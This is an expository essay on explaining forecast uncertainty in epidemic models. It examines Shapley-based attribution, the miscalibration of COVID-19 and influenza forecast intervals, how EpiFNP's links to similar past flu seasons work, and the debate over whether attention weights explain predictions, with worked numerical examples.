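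Sokol and Hüllermeier (2025), in *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability*, argue that counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the output to change, should be based on reliable estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But if the distinction between the two depends on the choice of inputs, any explanation that relies on that distinction will too.

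### Dividing the width among the inputs

Uncertainty attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the spread of a forecast. Several methods use Shapley values for this, which average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs can be added.

Suppose a model can use recent case counts and test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive. With neither input, its interval is 400 admissions wide. With cases only it is 200 wide, with positivity only 320, and with both 160. There are two possible orders:

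| Order | Reduction from cases | Reduction from positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cases first | 400 − 200 = 200 | 200 − 160 = 40 |
| Positivity first | 320 − 160 = 160 | 400 − 320 = 80 |
| Average | 180 | 60 |

The averages add up to 240, the full reduction from 400 to 160. Positivity narrows the interval less when the model already has the case counts, because the two inputs contain some of the same information.

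These scores explain why the interval is narrower than 400. They don't explain the remaining width of 160, which is what an official sees and asks about.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to conformal prediction intervals. To build one, an analyst trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the rest, and records the errors. If 80% of these errors are smaller than 120 admissions, the 80% interval for a new forecast is roughly the prediction plus or minus 120. The procedure guarantees that the intervals contain the outcome at least 80% of the time on average, provided the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Weeks in an epidemic are not exchangeable, because each week's infections lead to the next week's.

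In the simplest version, the interval is equally wide every week, so the scores are the same in July and January. Other versions let the width vary, for example by scaling it with an estimate of how much outcomes vary for similar inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues also calculate separate scores for the upper and lower ends. Their example is flood risk, where people care most about the upper bound of the river level. A manager worried about overload also cares most about the upper bound.

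They also try a second rule, the proportional Shapley value, which divides the overlap between inputs according to how much each achieves alone. In the example, it would assign about 171 to cases and about 69 to positivity. They suggest having more confidence in a ranking when both rules produce it.

The exact calculation trains a new model for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs need four models, and 20 need more than a million. Sampling only some orders of the inputs reduces this to at most one model per input for each order. Even so, the dashboard for animal-borne diseases described earlier could need more than 2,000 models for a single order.

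Retraining also makes the scores less faithful to the model in use. The interval that is 200 wide "with cases only" comes from a different model, trained without positivity. The scores therefore describe how useful each input is for building models of this type, and the agency's own model may use the inputs differently.

### Entropy, joint forecasts and ensembles

InfoSHAP, a method by Watson and colleagues, works without retraining and measures uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when an outcome is less predictable. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coins. A fair coin has an entropy of about 0.69, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.06. For a bell-shaped forecast, doubling the standard deviation always adds 0.69 to the entropy.

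The analyst holds some inputs at this week's values, fills in the others with values drawn from the data, and averages the entropy of the resulting forecasts. For a set of inputs S, this gives

v(S) = E[H(Y | inputs in S as observed, other inputs drawn from the data)]

where H is the entropy of the forecast and E is the average over the draws. The Shapley calculation then proceeds as before, with v(S) in place of the interval's width.

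The scores add up to the difference between this week's entropy and the average entropy over all weeks. If this week's forecast has a standard deviation of 100 and the others all have 50, the scores add up to about 0.69. A positive score means the input made this forecast less certain than usual. This comes closer to answering the official's question, because she probably wants to know why this week's range is wider than other weeks'. But the draws can combine January's case counts with July's positivity, and a network's forecast for such an unlikely combination may mean little.

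Forecasts for several weeks raise a further problem, because the outcomes in different weeks depend on each other. Suppose the forecasts for the next two weeks each have a standard deviation of 100. The standard deviation of the two-week total is about 141 if the outcomes are independent, and about 190 if their correlation is 0.8. A hospital ordering supplies for both weeks needs a larger reserve in the second case, although each week's forecast is the same. Any method that explains each week separately would give a score of zero to an input that affected only the correlation.

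Koenen and colleagues therefore calculate scores for each week alone, for each week given the earlier ones, and for all the weeks jointly. The scores for each week given the earlier ones add up to the joint scores, which shows in which weeks of the forecast an input's effect arises. They demonstrate the method on several models, including Chronos-T5, an earlier network in the same family as Chronos-2. RespiCast could not apply it to the files that teams submit, because these contain separate quantiles for each week and no information on how the values for different weeks depend on each other.

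*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) introduced another calculation for ensembles. The analyst divides each model's prediction among the inputs, then measures how much each input's share varies across models. Suppose the three models with means of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 each start from a baseline of 500. Cases add 300 in every model, while positivity adds 100, 200 and 300. The variance of the shares is zero for cases and 6,667 for positivity, so all of the disagreement comes from positivity, even though cases add more to the average prediction.

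When the shares move together, their separate variances do not add up to the variance of their sum. If cases added 250, 300 and 350, and positivity added 150, 200 and 250, each input would have a variance of 1,667. Together they would account for only half of the 6,667. The rest is covariance, which belongs to neither input alone. The calculation also leaves out the variance of 2,500 within each model.

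### How well attribution works in tests

In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues tested the ensemble calculation with several ways of dividing a prediction among its inputs. They used images of handwritten digits and wine-quality data with 11 inputs. They created each ensemble by repeatedly switching off random parts of one network, rather than training many networks.

One test repeated the attribution for the same wine with different random seeds and compared the rankings of the inputs. Gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, had rank correlations of about 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. SHAP, which here estimated Shapley values by sampling, had a correlation of about 0.01, so a second run would produce an essentially unrelated ranking.

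Yet the same SHAP scores reached a cosine similarity of 0.96. This is probably because SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over the 11 inputs. The entropy of its scores was about 2.38, and perfectly even scores would have given 2.40. Two sets of nearly equal scores have a high cosine similarity even when their order is arbitrary.

In another test, the researchers moved an input far outside its usual range, which should raise its share of the uncertainty. For the wine data, the altered input rose in the ranking with gradient-based methods but fell with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. For the images, the altered parts fell in the ranking with every method. Two measures meant to capture this response to an altered input were almost uncorrelated.

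These results do not rule out every use of Shapley values. The ensemble calculation needs shares that add up exactly and contain no sampling noise, so the researchers expected SHAP and LIME to do badly and included them partly to check their own tests. They did not test InfoSHAP or the conformal method, and they used no epidemic data. Still, an agency that wants to publish an attribution should at least rerun it with new random seeds and check whether the ranking stays the same.

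In *Explaining Uncertainty*, a doctoral proposal that uses nurse scheduling as its case study, Schiller reviewed six earlier methods and found none designed specifically for time series. Evidence from users is also scarce. Wang and colleagues report that explanations helped medical experts more than uncertainty scores alone, raising their confidence in correct predictions and lowering it in incorrect ones. However, the predictions were medical diagnoses, and a doctor who learns that an input is too vague can ask the patient for more detail. A public health official cannot do the same when a forecast depends on how people will behave next month.

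### When the interval is too narrow

All these methods take the model's stated uncertainty as given. If the interval is miscalibrated, its width is wrong, and accurately explaining how the inputs produced that width will not correct it.

Prediction intervals for epidemic forecasts have been badly miscalibrated when users most needed them. Lopez and colleagues found that the US hub's 95% intervals contained the eventual case count less than half the time as cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the hub ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories. Repeated failures like these led CDC to stop posting the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the eventual count fell outside the 95% interval for most locations at every horizon.

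Teams generally predicted too few cases while the epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. The hub's baseline predicted that cases would stay at last week's level, with a range based on past errors. It still beat most teams in both phases, and Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider range. Data revisions don't seem to have caused the teams' poor results, which were essentially unchanged when the researchers excluded weeks with revised counts.

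Influenza forecasts had a milder version of the problem. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals in 2022–23 fell from about 86% one week ahead to 78% four weeks ahead. While admissions rose and peaked that winter, only one model kept its coverage above 80%, and its name indicates that it used human judgement.

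European studies found a similar pattern for COVID-19. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered autumn 2020, when both countries were changing their restrictions and testing strategies, and found that intervals were generally too narrow. A follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, pooled these results with those from early 2021. Ensemble forecasts of deaths were satisfactory, but interval coverage for cases was clearly too low at two weeks ahead or more. The Australian ensemble tended to predict peaks that were too high, but its four-week intervals still contained the actual peaks in its published examples from early 2022.

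An attribution can mislead when the forecast interval has low coverage. Suppose the earlier interval of 160 admissions is meant to be a 95% interval but contains the outcome only half the time. If the errors are bell-shaped and centred on the forecast, an interval with true 95% coverage would have to be about 2.9 times as wide, or 465 admissions, which is wider than the 400 the model gave with no inputs. The attribution would still attribute a 240-admission narrowing of the range to cases and positivity, so an official who read it would have reasons to believe in a precision that the forecast doesn't have.

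A developer could still use the scores to find likely faults, such as positivity narrowing the interval as much after a change in testing rules as before. But the official needs a warning, which may have to come from outside the model.

Le and colleagues propose a separate "trustability" score for how far a forecast can be trusted. If genetic sequencing showed a new variant spreading while the ensemble still used parameters for the old ones, the score would fall. The score could come from a second model that predicts when forecasts will become unreliable, or from experts who know about upcoming events and policies. It addresses changed behaviour and unfamiliar conditions, which a score for the model's own inputs can miss, but it has no formula or test results yet.

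### Whether to explain an unusable forecast

In *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, Breeden (2025) argues that people ask for explanations too early. Breeden writes about lending, where regulators expect lenders to explain their decisions. In Breeden's view, a lender should first check whether the forecast for an applicant is certain enough to use, and look for an explanation only if it is, because explaining an unusable forecast is pointless. If the forecast is too uncertain, the lender should use a simpler model, such as a traditional logistic regression.

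The argument depends on the claim that explanations are unstable where forecasts are uncertain. Breeden tested this on four artificial functions, using several measures of instability and several of uncertainty. Two pairs of measures had correlations between 0.95 and 1.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. In one pair, "uncertainty" is how much the output varies when someone changes the inputs slightly, and "instability" is how steeply the output changes with the inputs. Breeden's own derivation shows that, for small changes, one is a multiple of the other. Neither involves comparing a forecast with what happened, so a model that predicted 1,000 admissions every week would count as perfectly certain.

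Another measure, whether the same inputs stay at the top of the ranking, is closer to what a user would mean by a stable explanation. Its correlation with the same measure of uncertainty was slightly positive, between 0.07 and 0.30, although it should be negative if Breeden is right.

Checking the forecast first is still good advice, and epidemic forecasters could fall back on the hub's baseline if the forecast fails the check. The check has to include calibration, which Breeden also treats as a precondition for relying on a model's probabilities. A manager who checked only the width of the COVID-19 intervals in November 2020 might have accepted them because they were narrow.

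The main objection to Breeden is that officials most need reasons when the range is wide. A lender can pass an uncertain application to another model, but if the hospital's fallback also gives a wide range, the manager still has to decide about the ward. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* similarly argues that even when people have to set a model aside, knowing what made it uncertain lets them understand that decision and explain it to others.

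*Getting a CLUE* (2020) gives the example of a doctor whose system warns her not to rely on its output. If it also shows which of the patient's features are anomalous for the model, she knows what to examine. The paper's method searches for a realistic input that is similar to the original but gives a more certain prediction. The differences between the two inputs explain the uncertainty. For an influenza forecast, the method might show that the range would be much narrower if the curve had no third peak. An epidemiologist could then check whether another virus was causing that peak.

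Breeden's rule works better for explanations of the median than of the width of the range. If next month's admissions could be anywhere between 200 and 2,000, it hardly matters which inputs put the median at 900 instead of 950. But it could matter a great deal if the range is wide because of one model, as it was in Victoria in March 2022. A health official who knew this could have asked to see the forecast without that model, and asked the model's developers what they thought the other teams had missed.

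## What does a model explain when it names similar past seasons?

Some developers explain a forecast by telling a health official that this flu season looks like past ones, such as 2005, 2006 and 2010, and that the forecast reflects that similarity. To an epidemiologist who worked through those winters, this is more useful than a list of attribution scores. EpiFNP, the influenza model introduced earlier, is a good test case because its developers use past seasons to explain both the forecast and the width of its range.

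### EpiDeep, the predecessor

The idea in EpiFNP came from an older neural network, EpiDeep. In *EpiDeep*, Adhikari, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue that knowing which past season the current one resembles helps policy experts focus their efforts, because the resemblance may come from the environment, geography or virus strain. The closest season can also change during a winter. In one region of the United States, the 2012/13 curve was closest to 2011/12 at the start, 2003/04 in the middle and 2009/10 at the end.

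Comparing the current season with past ones is awkward because the current one is unfinished. One component of EpiDeep embeds the current season together with past seasons cut off at the same week, and another embeds the past seasons at full length. A third component uses the past seasons, which have both embeddings, to learn how to translate a cut-off embedding into a full-length one. This translation then places the current season among the complete seasons months before it ends.

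EpiDeep's last layers combine two encodings of the current season. One gives the season's position relative to past seasons. The other comes from a separate recurrent network, which reads the weekly figures in order and keeps a running summary. Naming the closest past season therefore describes only part of what goes into the forecast.

Adhikari and colleagues also tested a simple method that averages the past seasons closest to the current curve, so naming those seasons would completely explain its forecast. One of the models on ECDC's list works in a similar way. Both methods in the test forecast the percentage of visits to doctors that were for influenza-like illness, weighted by state population. For short-term forecasts, the root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, averaged 0.92 percentage points for the simple method and 0.54 for EpiDeep over the seven national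 seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17. The simple method predicted the height of the peak better in three of the seven seasons, including 2014/15, when its error was 0.18, against 2.26 for EpiDeep. EpiDeep was more accurate for the weekly forecasts that hospitals use most, but the seasons it names explain its forecasts less completely.

### From an unfinished season to a forecast

EpiFNP starts from the same weekly percentages. Its encoder, a recurrent network with attention weights, turns the season so far into the random embedding described earlier. The same encoder processes past seasons at full length. EpiFNP has no separate component for mapping between unfinished and complete seasons, so the encoder has to learn to place the embedding of an unfinished season near those of the complete seasons it resembles.

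The model then draws its links to past seasons at random, each with probability exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings. In any one draw, a linked season counts the same whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.9.

The linked seasons determine what Kamarthi and colleagues call the local latent variable, another list of random numbers. Each number z in the list comes from a normal distribution:

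z ~ Normal(mean = C × Σ aⱼ, variance = exp(C × Σ bⱼ))

The sums run over the linked seasons. The network calculates aⱼ and bⱼ from the embedding of past season j, and C is a constant that should turn the sums into averages.

Two other quantities feed into the forecast. The first, the global latent variable, is a weighted average of the embeddings of all past seasons, whether or not they have links. It doesn't depend on the current season, so it is the same every week apart from random variation. The second is the current season's embedding, which goes straight to the output. Kamarthi and colleagues added this direct path because the other inputs come from past seasons and may miss something new in the current one.

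A final small network takes all three and produces the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the coming percentage. The model repeats the random draws and combines the results to produce the forecast.

The developers train all these parts together by having the model predict past seasons from their opening weeks. They describe the reference seasons as including the complete curve of every past season, and they don't mention excluding the season being predicted. If they didn't exclude it, the best match in training for the first half of 2008/09 could be the complete 2008/09 curve, which includes the weeks the model is trying to predict. A new season has no such match, so its links may be less informative than those in training.

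### When no season is linked

Suppose three past seasons have edge probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If γ is 1, their distances from the current season are about 0.32, 0.47 and 0.60. The chance that a draw links the current season to none of them is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006.

Now suppose the current season becomes unusual and the distances grow to about 1.10, 1.27 and 1.52. The probabilities fall to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chance of no link rises to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. In about half the draws, then, no past season contributes to the local variable. Both sums are zero in those draws, so each number in the variable follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of exp(0) = 1, which contains no information about this season or any other.

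The same three seasons can top the ranking whether the model has close matches or almost none, so an official who hears only their names can't tell which is true. Unlike attention weights, edge probabilities don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low when few past seasons match closely. A ranking doesn't show this, so anyone who publishes the names should publish the probabilities too.

Kamarthi and colleagues incorrectly give the constant C as the number of links; multiplying by that number does not produce an average. EpiFNP adapts a general method from *The Functional Neural Process* (Louizos, Schutte and colleagues, 2019), where the constant is one divided by the sum of the number of links and a tiny amount that prevents division by zero.

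Dividing by the number of links gives very different results from multiplying by it. For three linked seasons with a values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and b values of −1, dividing gives a mean of 0.4 and a variance of exp(−1), or about 0.37. Multiplying gives a mean of 3.6 and a variance of exp(−9), or about 0.0001. The printed formula multiplies, which is probably a misprint, since the paper describes C as a normalization. Both versions give the standard normal when there are no links. Otherwise, rebuilding the model from the printed formula would produce a different relationship between the links and the uncertainty than dividing would.

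### How well EpiFNP forecasts

Kamarthi and colleagues tested the model on US national data from 2014/15 to 2019/20. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, in percentage points of doctor visits, and calibration by the average gap between stated and actual coverage. If a model's 80% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, the gap at that level is 0.1. Lower values are better for both. The table compares EpiFNP with EpiDeep and two statistical models. Delta Density learns how much the percentage tends to change from week to week, and Empirical Bayes builds forecasts from the curves of past seasons.

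| Model | Error at 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Calibration score at 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiFNP | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.035 |
| Delta Density | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| EpiDeep | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

EpiFNP's advantage is clearest at four weeks, where its error was 0.78 against 0.94 for the next best model and its calibration score was 0.035 against 0.085. At three weeks, it tied with Delta Density on error and was barely ahead of Empirical Bayes on calibration. But no other model did well on both measures.

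EpiFNP's regional calibration results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text describes EpiFNP as the clear winner there too, but the average scores in the supplement are 0.15, 0.11 and 0.13 for EpiFNP and 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12 for Delta Density.

These tests were also run on past seasons. Kamarthi and colleagues published their code with a single file of percentages for 2003 to 2020. If the tests used that file, the model was given corrected figures that a forecaster would not have had at the time. That would remove one of the main difficulties of real forecasting. It might also change which past seasons look similar, because late corrections affect the end of the curve.

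### The match with 2005, 2006 and 2010

To explain a forecast, Kamarthi and colleagues sample the graph many times and average the edge probabilities for each past season. Their example is a three-week-ahead forecast from week 21 of the 2015/16 season, which is late February if the weeks count from the start of October. The most likely links were to 2005, 2006 and 2010. They plot these seasons next to the 2015/16 curve and conclude that the patterns are clearly very similar.

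The plot shows that the choice is plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not that the forecast depended on those three winters. The data begin in 2003/04, so the model had at most 12 complete seasons to choose from. The best three of 12 flu curves will often look fairly similar to a new one, since most flu seasons rise in early winter and fall by spring. A stronger test would compare the model's choice with the seasons whose curves are closest by a simple distance measure. If the two agreed, the simple measure would be enough to find similar seasons. Otherwise, the developers would have to show that using the network's choice gives better forecasts.

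The named seasons might also change when the developers retrain the network. They ran their experiments five times to test whether the gains in accuracy were statistically significant, but they don't report whether the same seasons ranked highest each time.

A link also does not show which part of a past season mattered. In the method of Louizos and colleagues, each past example contributes its input and its known outcome, whereas in EpiFNP a past season contributes an embedding of its entire curve. When EpiFNP links the current season to 2005, its forecast for the next three weeks need not match what happened in those weeks of 2005, though an official may assume that it will.

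### Do weak links explain a wide range?

Kamarthi and colleagues also use the links to explain uncertainty. In their example, the forecast ranges were wider around the peaks in weeks 12 and 22, and the link probabilities were lower there than in the surrounding weeks. They reason that low probabilities lead to a greater variety of small sets of linked seasons, which makes the local variable vary more and widens the forecast range.

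For example, suppose every past season has the same a and b, so that z has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 if there is at least one link, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 if there is none. The law of total variance then gives z a variance of about 0.26 when the edge probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and about 0.88 when they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

But this result depends on the values the network has learned. If z had a variance of 4 whenever there was a link, the same fall in the probabilities would reduce its variance from about 3.99 to 2.74. The design allows this, because the network can give b any value. A more variable z also may not produce a wider range, because the final network determines how variation in z affects the forecast.

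Weak links and wide ranges could also have a common cause in the variance of the embeddings. The encoder gives each embedding its own variance, which may be larger when the curve has an unusual shape. For example, if the embedding were a single number, with γ = 1, and a past season differed from the current one by exactly 0.5, the edge probability would be 0.78. If the difference instead varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the average edge probability would be only 0.53. The same variance also reaches the output through the direct path, where it can widen the range even if the links contribute nothing.

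An analyst could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the links at their earlier strength in a peak week and checking whether the range narrows. The paper reports only that the two patterns occur together.

### Routes around the links

The links explain the prediction less completely because the input also affects it through the direct path. In the simplest version of the method, which Louizos and colleagues begin with, the input affects the prediction only through the links. That version gives the same uninformative prediction for every input that is far from all past examples. A full list of its links would at least show which past examples it used.

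They note that this restriction can hinder extrapolation and offer a second version with an optional direct path. EpiFNP includes the direct path and adds the global variable, which together can produce a forecast without any contribution from the links. If the final network ignored the local variable, the model would still compute edge probabilities from the embeddings, and the developers could still present 2005, 2006 and 2010 as the reason for the forecast.

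This matters most in unusual seasons such as 2019/20, which had a third peak and in which EpiFNP's error was 18% lower than the best competing model's. The global variable cannot have contained information about the new rise, because it does not use data from the current season. The links could reflect the rise only by selecting different past seasons. Information about the rise probably came largely through the direct path, which exists for such cases. A list of similar past winters would therefore have explained little about one of the model's most impressive forecasts.

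The supplement contains the best evidence that the links do matter. Kamarthi and colleagues removed parts of the model and measured how well the reduced versions forecast:

| Version | Error at 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Calibration score at 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.035 |
| No local variable | 0.99 | 1.45 | 1.51 | 0.29 |
| No global variable | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 0.19 |
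| No randomness in the embedding | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| No local variable and no randomness | 1.18 | 1.39 | 1.83 | 0.47 |
| No global variable and no randomness | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Removing the local variable, the only route from the links to the output, nearly doubles the four-week error and makes the calibration score about eight times worse. This supports the developers' view that the links matter for the forecast range.

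However, removing the global variable reduces accuracy more. That variable draws on every past season, so a list of the most similar seasons doesn't describe its contribution.

The last row of the table complicates any ranking of the parts, because the effect of removing one evidently depends on which others are present. Removing the global variable raises the four-week error from 0.78 to 2.45, but removing the randomness in the embedding as well lowers it to 0.90. At three weeks, this reduced model has a slightly lower error than the full one, although its calibration is very poor. If the developers retrained the network for each version, as is usual in such tests, the remaining parts could have learned to compensate for the missing one.

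All of these versions have the direct path. The closest comparison to using the direct path alone is a plain recurrent network in the main results, which has no past seasons to link to and had a four-week error of 2.12. This suggests that EpiFNP gets much of its accuracy from access to past seasons, but the plain network was trained separately and may use the current curve differently.

Even strong average effects would not show that 2005 influenced the forecast in week 21 of 2015/16. To test that, someone would have to switch off the link to 2005 and rerun the forecast. The 2005 season would still contribute through the global variable, so measuring its total influence would require another test.

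### What an epidemiologist can check

Despite these gaps, an epidemiologist can investigate a named season in a way that she can't investigate a single number in an embedding. She can look up which strain circulated in 2005, which age groups fell ill, how well the vaccine matched the virus and when schools were on holiday. She may also know that a surveillance network changed its reporting that year. EpiFNP receives only the weekly percentages, so its forecast used none of this other information.

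Kamarthi and colleagues write that similar seasons are very helpful for understanding how the prevalent strain behaves. The similarity is a reason to look up the strain, but it is not evidence about the strain, because the network compares embeddings of illness curves, and different viruses can produce similar curves.

In EpiDeep's regional example, the closest match for the end of the 2012/13 season was 2009/10, the season of the H1N1 pandemic. But when Adhikari and colleagues grouped complete seasons by their embeddings, 2009/10 was so different from the others that it formed its own group. An official who heard in spring 2013 that the season resembled 2009/10 might have prepared for a pandemic. A more careful forecaster would have explained that only the last part of the curve was similar, and that this implied nothing about the virus.

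The epidemiologist's check is also useful only to the extent that the named season actually influenced the forecast. Suppose a hospital opens an extra ward when the chance of overload exceeds 20%. The model gives 25% and names a past season with many severe cases. The epidemiologist finds that a more dangerous strain was circulating then, so the manager cuts the estimate to 15% and keeps the ward closed. If running the model without that season would have lowered its estimate only to 24%, the poor match was not a good reason for the cut. The milder strain might itself be a good reason, because the model doesn't take it into account. But then the manager should estimate how much a milder strain reduces admissions, and the named season has only prompted them to consider strains.

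An expert's objection would be more useful if it could change the forecast as well as the reader's trust in it. *Incorporating Expert Guidance in Epidemic Forecasting* (2021) describes a related method that adds expert guidance to EpiDeep. A simple version for EpiFNP would let an epidemiologist exclude a season she considers a bad match and compare the forecasts with and without it. She would then know whether her objection matters before anyone acts on the forecast.

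### Several data sources

Kamarthi and colleagues named using several data sources as a next step for EpiFNP, and their later model, CAMul, does this. According to the survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), both models build their forecast distributions from embeddings of historical data. CAMul represents the information and uncertainty in each source separately and can change the weight it gives to each.

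Similar past seasons would be a less complete explanation for a model that weighs several data sources. Suppose a model uses both illness reports and laboratory tests, and the illness reports closely match those from 2005. If the model gives most of the weight to the laboratory tests that week, the match may have little effect on the forecast. An official would need to know the weight of each source to judge how much the match matters, and would also need evidence that the weights reliably show each source's influence on the forecast.

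## Do attention weights show what a forecast relied on?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether heat maps of attention weights explain anything, and tests on forecasting models in 2026 gave conflicting results. The weights seem to offer immediate evidence of what a forecast relied on, because a developer can read them without running the model again. The developer can then easily draw them as a heat map over weeks, regions or data sources and present the darkest square as the main reason for the forecast.

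### How a network calculates the weights

An attention step works on a set of items, such as weeks or regions. The network turns each item into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It forms a third list, the query, to represent what it is looking for. It then scores each item by how well its key matches the query, converts the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

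αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of item i, and d is the number of entries in the key. q · kᵢ is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of q and kᵢ and adding the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Some networks calculate the scores differently but convert them into weights and average the values in the same way.

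A weight's apparent meaning depends on what the items are. If they are weeks, a weight of 0.67 on the latest one suggests that the forecast relied mainly on last week's count. Weights on regions look like a map of where the useful information came from, and weights on variables look like a ranking of data sources. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a 2021 forecasting network designed to be interpretable, produces one set of weights over past time steps and another over variables.

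These readings assume that an item's value contains only that item's data, which is often untrue. In a recurrent network such as EpiFNP's encoder, the summary for week 10 also contains information from weeks 1 to 9, so a weight of 0.5 on week 10 doesn't mean that half the result came from week 10's count.

### One forecast, two stories

Even without this complication, weights can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model forecasts admissions per 100,000 people as a weighted average of the values from regions A, B and C, which are 10, 10 and 4. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the forecast is 7 + 1 + 0.8 = 8.8. With weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it is 1 + 7 + 0.8 = 8.8. The forecast is the same, but a heat map of the weights would make region A look like the main influence in the first case and region B in the second.

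The two sets of weights would give different results on new data. If region A's value rose to 13 and the weights stayed the same, the first set would give 10.9 and the second 9.1. Each set could correctly describe a different model.

To check a description, an analyst can mask a region, which means setting its weight to zero and scaling up the others so that they again add up to one. With the first set of weights, this gives:

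| Region | Value | Weight | Forecast without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.7 | 6.0 | −2.8 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 8.67 | −0.13 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | 10.0 | +1.2 |

Region C has twice the weight of region B but nine times the effect. In this simple model, masking an item with weight α changes the forecast by α/(1 − α) × (forecast − value), so the effect also depends on how far the item's value is from the forecast. Masking a region with a weight of 0.9 would change nothing if its value equalled the forecast. Weights and effects differ even in this model, where the forecast is just the weighted average, and a real network processes that average further before it produces a forecast.

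### The dispute of 2019

The argument about attention began with networks that classify text or answer questions about it. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

They checked whether the weights agreed with two other measures, one based on gradients and the other on the change in output when they left a word out. They then looked for alternative weights by shuffling the originals at random and by searching for "adversarial" weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction practically unchanged.

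According to the review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights did not correlate consistently with either measure, and many alternative sets of weights gave similar outputs. Jain and Wallace argued that if a very different heat map fits the same prediction, it is hard to claim that the original one explains that prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero, instead of replacing the weights, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. They called the single-weight results tentatively positive for attention, but erasing the highest weight did not change the decision in the vast majority of cases. This surprised them because some of the models typically averaged over ten or fewer sentences, so one might expect the highest-weighted sentence to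 matter.

Checking whether a decision changes is a coarse way to measure what an epidemic forecast relied on, but it is close to what a hospital manager cares about. Suppose a hospital's threshold for opening a ward is a 20% probability of overload. If masking the region with the highest attention weight lowers the forecast probability from 35% to 30%, the hospital would still open the ward, so that region did not determine the decision.

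Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace found their alternative weights. A trained network calculates its attention weights from the input, using the same parameters every time. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, independently of those parameters, so there may be no single network that would produce all of the alternatives. In the three-region example, weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 also give 8.8, but that does not show that any model trained on the data would use them.

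Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones to see whether a task needed attention. They retrained networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally varied. They also trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, which is harder than adjusting the weights for one text at a time. Finally, they froze the attention weights from a trained network and used them in a much simpler one that processed each word without its context. Training could produce different attention weights, but these helped the simpler network less than the original weights did. They concluded that the earlier work had not ruled out attention as an explanation.

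How freely the weights can vary seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports attempts to train such adversarial networks for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attempts failed to produce different weights for these tasks, so this part of the study was limited to classification.

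Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022) and stressed that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word differently. Jain and Wallace's results count against presenting a heat map as the only possible account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave reason not to dismiss the weights as arbitrary, but their results don't establish that a particular prediction depended on the word with the highest weight. Serrano and Smith's masking comes closest to testing that claim, which is about faithfulness.

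Alternative weights are likely to be a common problem in epidemic forecasts, because flu curves in neighbouring regions often rise and fall together. If regions A and B both report 10, a model can shift weight between them without changing the forecast. A fair caption for the first heat map would therefore be "80% of the weight went to two regions with similar counts", without singling out region A.

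### Weights in several layers

Models that link regions often apply attention more than once. In each layer of a graph attention network, the network updates each region's summary by averaging it with its neighbours' summaries. After two layers, a region's summary also contains information from its neighbours' neighbours. Each layer has its own weights, so each link in a two-layer network has two, and developers who want one number per link usually average them.

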